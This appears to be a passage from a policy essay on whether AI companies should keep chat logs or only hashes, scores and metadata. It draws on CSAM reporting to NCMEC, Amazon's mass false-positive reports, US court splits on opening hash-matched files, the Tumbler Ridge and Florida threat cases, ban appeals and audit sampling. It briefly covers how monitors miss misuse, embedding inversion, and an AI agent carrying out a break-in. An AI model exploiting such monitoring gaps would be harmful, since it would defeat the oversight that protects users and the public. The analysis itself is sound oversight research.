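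US prosecutors have also said that a Twitter engineer looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 while working on behalf of Saudi Arabia. Monitoring should catch this. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest flagging sudden surges in downloads, flagging suspicious downloads just before someone leaves a job, and planting fake records that an honest user would have no reason to open. These measures work best against people who take a lot. A reviewer who opens one dangerous answer during normal work and remembers it does nothing a monitor would notice, which is a good reason to hide the instructions from most reviewers.

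### Who assigns the grade

A conversation is harder to grade than a dataset. Under the BDL proposal, scientists would classify their data before collecting it, using rules about virus families and types of measurement, and a committee would review the decision. A company can't classify a chat before the user has written it, and it would need software to assign the grade because having people read every file first would defeat the purpose. If the software sets the grade too low, too many people see the instructions, and if it sets the grade too high, an appeal reviewer may be unable to open the text that would clear an innocent user.

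The company also has an interest in how files are graded. The most hazardous answers are usually its own worst failures, so it can truthfully call a file too dangerous to show and also avoid embarrassment. For biology, Bloomfield and colleagues would put an independent board in charge of the rules. An AI company could let an outside panel open a random sample of its most restricted files each year, excluding CSAM, and lower the grade of any that didn't need such tight restriction.

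## What investigators, courts and auditors can do without the original

Much of the disagreement over what to keep is about whether a derivative, such as a hash, score or one-line summary, can replace the original conversation. If a derivative were enough to find a suspect, prove a crime or clear an innocent user, a company would have little reason to keep the conversation. Recent cases suggest that a derivative can often show that something happened and whose account was involved. It rarely shows what the content meant or whether the company judged it correctly.

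### What police can act on

Police who receive a report need to know where the suspect or the child is. NCMEC calls a company a "poor reporter" if it files more than 100 reports and at least half of them give no location, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Grindr, a dating app, gave a location in only 4% of its 111,000 reports in 2025. More than 90% of xAI's 135,000 reports were initially unusable because they contained too little information about the user.

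None of this missing information is original content. A company can keep an IP address or an email address after deleting every conversation. Because xAI still had fuller user details, it was later able to resubmit all its past reports with them.

Metadata doesn't show what the suspect did. In 2025 NCMEC received more than 133,000 reports that involved generative AI but didn't contain enough information to show how anyone had used it, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Police who gave feedback on Snapchat's reports judged over 80% of them unusable. After Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies, Snapchat began including more chat history in its reports, and xAI the prompts used to generate images. NCMEC said in August that the companies' reports had become more useful to police, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation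 Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). The companies improved their metadata at the same time, so it isn't clear how much the extra content helped.

Analysts also learn things from the files that they couldn't work out from a hash, such as whether an image is AI-generated. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labeled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, whereas the companies had marked just over 11,000. Police use this label to decide which reports to pursue first.

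### Amazon's million reports

Amazon scans public web data for known CSAM before training its AI models on it. In 2025 it sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports of possible CSAM, almost three-quarters of the AI-related reports NCMEC received that year. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (January 2026) said that Amazon had no details about the data's origin that could help investigators. NCMEC told Senator Grassley that police could not act on any of the reports.

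An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had built its systems "not to collect or retain information about the underlying content" or the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon as saying that it had warned NCMEC about the problem in 2024. Amazon had no account holder to identify for images scraped from the web, so the most useful detail would have been the web address where it found each one. NCMEC could have used that to try to get the image taken down.

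In an April letter to Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had since checked the files and found 99.60% of the reports to be false positives. They confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 and gave NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed ones where it could.

According to NewsX's *How did Amazon detect so much child sexual abuse material*, Amazon compared the data with a database of hashes and preferred to report too much rather than miss something. Almost all its reports were wrong. Amazon's letter doesn't give a cause, but the most likely one is a perceptual hash with a very loose matching threshold, since cryptographic hashes almost never match by accident. The letter also doesn't explain how the reviewers got the files. Somebody must have been able to open them, because Amazon couldn't have discovered the errors from the hashes alone.

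Amazon now has people check these finds before it reports them. Its reports include the file, the file's name and the web address it came from.

### Whether police may open a matched file

US courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company has identified only by its hash. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. Under the *private search doctrine*, police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they need a warrant to go further. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court let federal agents reopen a parcel in which FedEx workers had found bags of white powder. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), it ruled against FBI agents who had watched films without a warrant after a private recipient had seen little more than the boxes.

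A hash match falls between the two. Someone at Google has viewed what should be the same image, but nobody has opened this user's copy. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *United States v. Miller* (2020) allowed police to open the file without a warrant, but the Ninth in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) and the Second in *United States v. Maher* (2024) required one.

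Two more appeals courts took opposite sides in 2026. In *United States v. Lowers*, decided in March, Google's system had matched 156 files in one account, and its staff had opened 31 of them. A detective in Virginia then opened three of the others without a warrant. The Fourth Circuit held that this was an illegal search, partly because prosecutors had offered no evidence of how often Google's system makes mistakes. The judges also reasoned that the match had produced only a serial number, whereas the detective could describe the pictures after opening the files. They added that even a perfect algorithm would repeat any mistake made by the person who first labeled the image. The court still upheld the conviction because police found the evidence supporting it months later, after the suspect had agreed to interviews and a search of his devices.

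In July the Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about a file in a Gmail account. In *United States v. Brillhart*, Judge Newsom (2026) rejected the comparison with a label on a film box because a computer calculates a hash from the file's contents. He thought a computer was less likely to confuse two images than a person comparing them by eye. The prosecutors, unlike those in *Lowers*, had called witnesses to explain how reliable the matching was.

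The two courts may have been discussing different technologies. The hash in *Brillhart* seems to have been MD5, a cryptographic hash. In *Lowers*, a Google employee said in a statement that the company's system could find "exact or very similar" images, which suggests a perceptual hash. At the *Lowers* hearing, the government's lawyer suggested the chance of error was less than one in 9.2 quintillion. That kind of figure makes sense for accidental matches between cryptographic hashes, but Amazon's reports show how misleading it could be if applied to every system called hash matching.

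Police seldom lose the evidence under the stricter rule, because a match can help them get a warrant. The judges in *United States v. Maher* said Google's match may well have given police probable cause for one. Wisconsin's Supreme Court sided with police in a similar case, *State v. Gasper*, in January 2026. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026), one justice disagreed with the majority about the search but thought the match and the subscriber's details justified searching the suspect's home even if nobody had viewed the file. The suspect asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and Wisconsin acknowledged in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that courts are divided. Lexipol, which trains police, advises officers to get a warrant before viewing any file that only a computer has identified.

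These rulings apply less clearly to chatbot conversations. A classifier that flags a new conversation isn't matching it to anything a person has already read, and Newsom left open whether a private search requires a human at some stage. If an employee has read the conversation, police have a much stronger argument that they may read the same text without a warrant. They are more likely to need one if the customer holds the logs and no employee can open them.

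### What a hash proves at trial

At trial, a cryptographic hash computed on the day of the company's report can show that nobody has altered the exhibit since. MD5 is no longer a good choice because researchers showed in 2004 that someone can deliberately create two different files with the same MD5 hash. A company setting up an evidence archive should use SHA-256 or an equally strong hash function.

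A hash can't show a jury what a picture depicts. In *Brillhart*, Google's reports used standard codes for the type of abuse in an image, but such a code records only the opinion of an employee who viewed another copy. Prosecutors still asked to show jurors a limited number of images and clips. The trial judge allowed this because the images and clips were direct evidence of the crimes, and the appeals court upheld the decision.

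Likewise, a hash of a conversation can help check a transcript only if somebody still has the transcript. Courts may also reject a company's own selection of chat logs, as two judges did in the *New York Times* lawsuit, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

### What the text did and did not do in Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). After OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, the shooter opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting in February 2026.

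Because OpenAI had the text, its staff could read it and debate whether the threat was credible. From a score alone, they would have known only that a classifier had flagged the text. Even with the text, OpenAI decided not to call the police. The plaintiffs allege that its investigators found a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part. Michigan Public (2026) quotes an apology by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not alerting police to the banned account.

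OpenAI kept the first account's messages, but they didn't lead it to the second account. A shared device or phone number is usually a better clue that two accounts belong to one person, and a company can keep that information without storing any conversations. Keeping the text longer would probably not have prevented the attack.

The text became much more important afterwards. The first seven lawsuits, filed in April, accuse OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, and making a defective product, according to Edelson (2026), the law firm that brought them. Thirty more followed in September, and the British Columbia government is suing too. To decide the defective-product claims, a court will need to know how ChatGPT replied, which a danger score for the user's messages wouldn't record.

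OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the logs secret. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, the US law on the privacy of stored messages. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found none of these persuasive and ordered the logs' release on December 8, noting that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

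Her order keeps exchanges that contain guidance on weapons and explosives out of the release, and gives the two sides 14 days to propose a narrow way of filing them under seal. The plaintiffs also asked her to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused, because a central question is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. If OpenAI had kept only a redacted version, that evidence might be gone.

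The release will also let the public read a dead teenager's conversations about her mental health. A company can limit which employees read a stored chat, but it can't promise that a court will restrict access too. Corley also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts rule that it doesn't, people seeking chatbot logs may avoid the obstacle Gambia met when it asked for Facebook's records, and users will have less protection.

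### The Florida arrest

In the Florida case, a woman allegedly told Claude on September 26, 2026, that she intended to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Early the next morning she allegedly mentioned getting a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers then informed the police, according to the arrest report cited by Tech Times UK. Deputies detained her at home without incident. She is charged with making a written threat, a second-degree felony (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The sheriff said she had described using AI like a "diary".

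Wilkins contrasts the case with Tumbler Ridge and suggests that Anthropic is at least trying to avoid a similar disaster. That may be true, but nobody knows whether the woman would have attacked anyone, and she has been charged but not convicted.

The alleged crime here consists of words, so prosecutors need the text and couldn't prove a threat with a label reading "violence, high risk". The defense may need the rest of the conversation to argue that the messages were private venting. Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, so a court may have to decide whether a message to a chatbot qualifies.

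The case does little to justify storing conversations for years. The first message was nine days old when the arrest made international news, so a short retention period would have been enough.

### Appealing against a ban

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic imposed 1.45 million bans and overturned 1,700, or about one for every 850 imposed. About 3.6% of banned users appealed, assuming one appeal each. In the first half of 2026, almost the same proportion appealed, but Anthropic overturned about one ban for every 270 imposed. These totals aren't enough to tell whether the bans became less accurate or the reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes.

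Whether an appeal needs the original depends on the reason for the ban. Someone banned for using Claude from an unsupported country can dispute the location data. Someone whose photo wrongly matched a hash needs a person to look at the photo, as Amazon's reviewers did. Someone whose question was misclassified needs the conversation.

Anthropic could publish how many bans it reverses on appeal, broken down by the reason for the ban and whether the reviewer still had the text. If appeals failed more often after deletion, that would be good evidence that deletion hurts innocent users. A company could also decide in advance what to do when the text is gone, such as restoring the account if the alleged breach was less serious. It would have to keep the text until a fixed deadline for appeals, or guilty users could wait until it was deleted and then appeal.

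### Checking an error rate after the content is gone

An auditor who has only scores can check that a company followed its own rules, for example that a person reviewed every conversation above a certain score. The auditor can't tell whether the scores were right, so someone has to compare them with the content before the company deletes it.

An auditor can check for false alarms with a small sample. If the auditor reads 300 randomly chosen flagged conversations and finds no mistakes, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all flagged conversations are mistakes. The company can then delete the sample and keep the counts. Amazon's problem would have shown up in a far smaller sample, since 20 files drawn at random from its million would have had a 92% chance of all being false matches.

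An outsider should choose the sample so that the company can't leave out embarrassing cases. Two people should label each conversation independently, because nobody can return to the text later to settle a disagreement. The results will become outdated if the company changes its definition of a breach. Until then, they could also serve in court as evidence of an error rate, which the prosecutors in *United States v. Lowers* did not have.

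Missed cases are much harder to count. In the earlier example of a billion conversations, the classifier missed 10 of the 100 dangerous ones. A random sample of a million unflagged conversations would have only about a 1% chance of including any of those 10. The company could send its own synthetic requests through the system and count how many the classifier catches, without using any user's text. But this tests only the kinds of misuse the company has thought of.

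To find other kinds, someone has to run a better detector over old conversations, as Anthropic did with its contractors' 133 million exchanges. A company that deletes everything after 30 days can look back only 30 days. It could keep embeddings and rescan those instead, but attackers can often recover short texts from the embeddings.

### Three cases under four policies

The table below applies four policies to an uploaded image of child sexual abuse (CSAM), a series of pathogen questions spread over several accounts, and a break-in carried out by an AI agent. It assumes the company always keeps account metadata. "Fingerprint" means a hash for a file, and an embedding and score for text. "Split custody" means the company can't read the content without help from a customer or custodian. The CSAM rows apply after the one-year US preservation period ends, because the company must keep a reported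 image until then.

| Case and policy | Investigators and courts | Detector builders | Person appealing | Auditors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **CSAM upload:** full retention | Can examine the image, with a warrant where required | May be able to train on it, but the law is unclear | Can ask a reviewer to look again | Company staff can check it; outside auditors can't |
| Deletion | Must rely on any copy sent to NCMEC | Can't use it | Can't get the company to look again | Can check only earlier samples |
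| Fingerprint | Can recognize the same file elsewhere, but can't show what it depicts | Can block known copies, but can't train on new images | Can ask whether the hash is still listed | Can count matches, but can't identify false ones |
| Split custody | Could recover the image, but each holder may be in illegal possession | Can't safely use it | Would need the holders' help | Outside auditors still can't view it |
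| **Pathogen questions across accounts:** full retention | Can read the series and connect accounts by content | Can train on real wording | Can point to innocent context | Can rescan old conversations |
| Deletion | Can connect accounts only by metadata | Must use synthetic examples | Must have saved a copy | Can use synthetic tests and earlier samples |
| Fingerprint | Can find similar questions, but can't judge intent | Can improve grouping, but can't correct misread questions | Can dispute the score, but can't show the context | Can rescan embeddings, but can't confirm the results |
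| Split custody | Can read the text with help, but may miss links between customers | Can use examples that customers volunteer | Can use the text if the holder cooperates | Can sample with the holders' consent |
| **Agent-run intrusion:** full retention | Can reconstruct the attack and look for other victims | Can train on the agent's actions | Can show that a client authorized a security test | Can find the warnings that the monitor missed |
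| Deletion | Must rely on victims' logs and metadata | Can use simulations and public malware | Must supply their own logs | Can test only simulated attacks |
| Fingerprint | Can match known malware, but can't reconstruct the attack | Can block known files | Can show a contract, but can't compare it with the agent's actions | Can check whether alerts went off, but not whether they were correct |
| Split custody | Can get good evidence if the customer is the victim, but may get none if it is the attacker | Can use examples that customers volunteer | Can open the logs and share them | Can replay the attack with the customer's consent |
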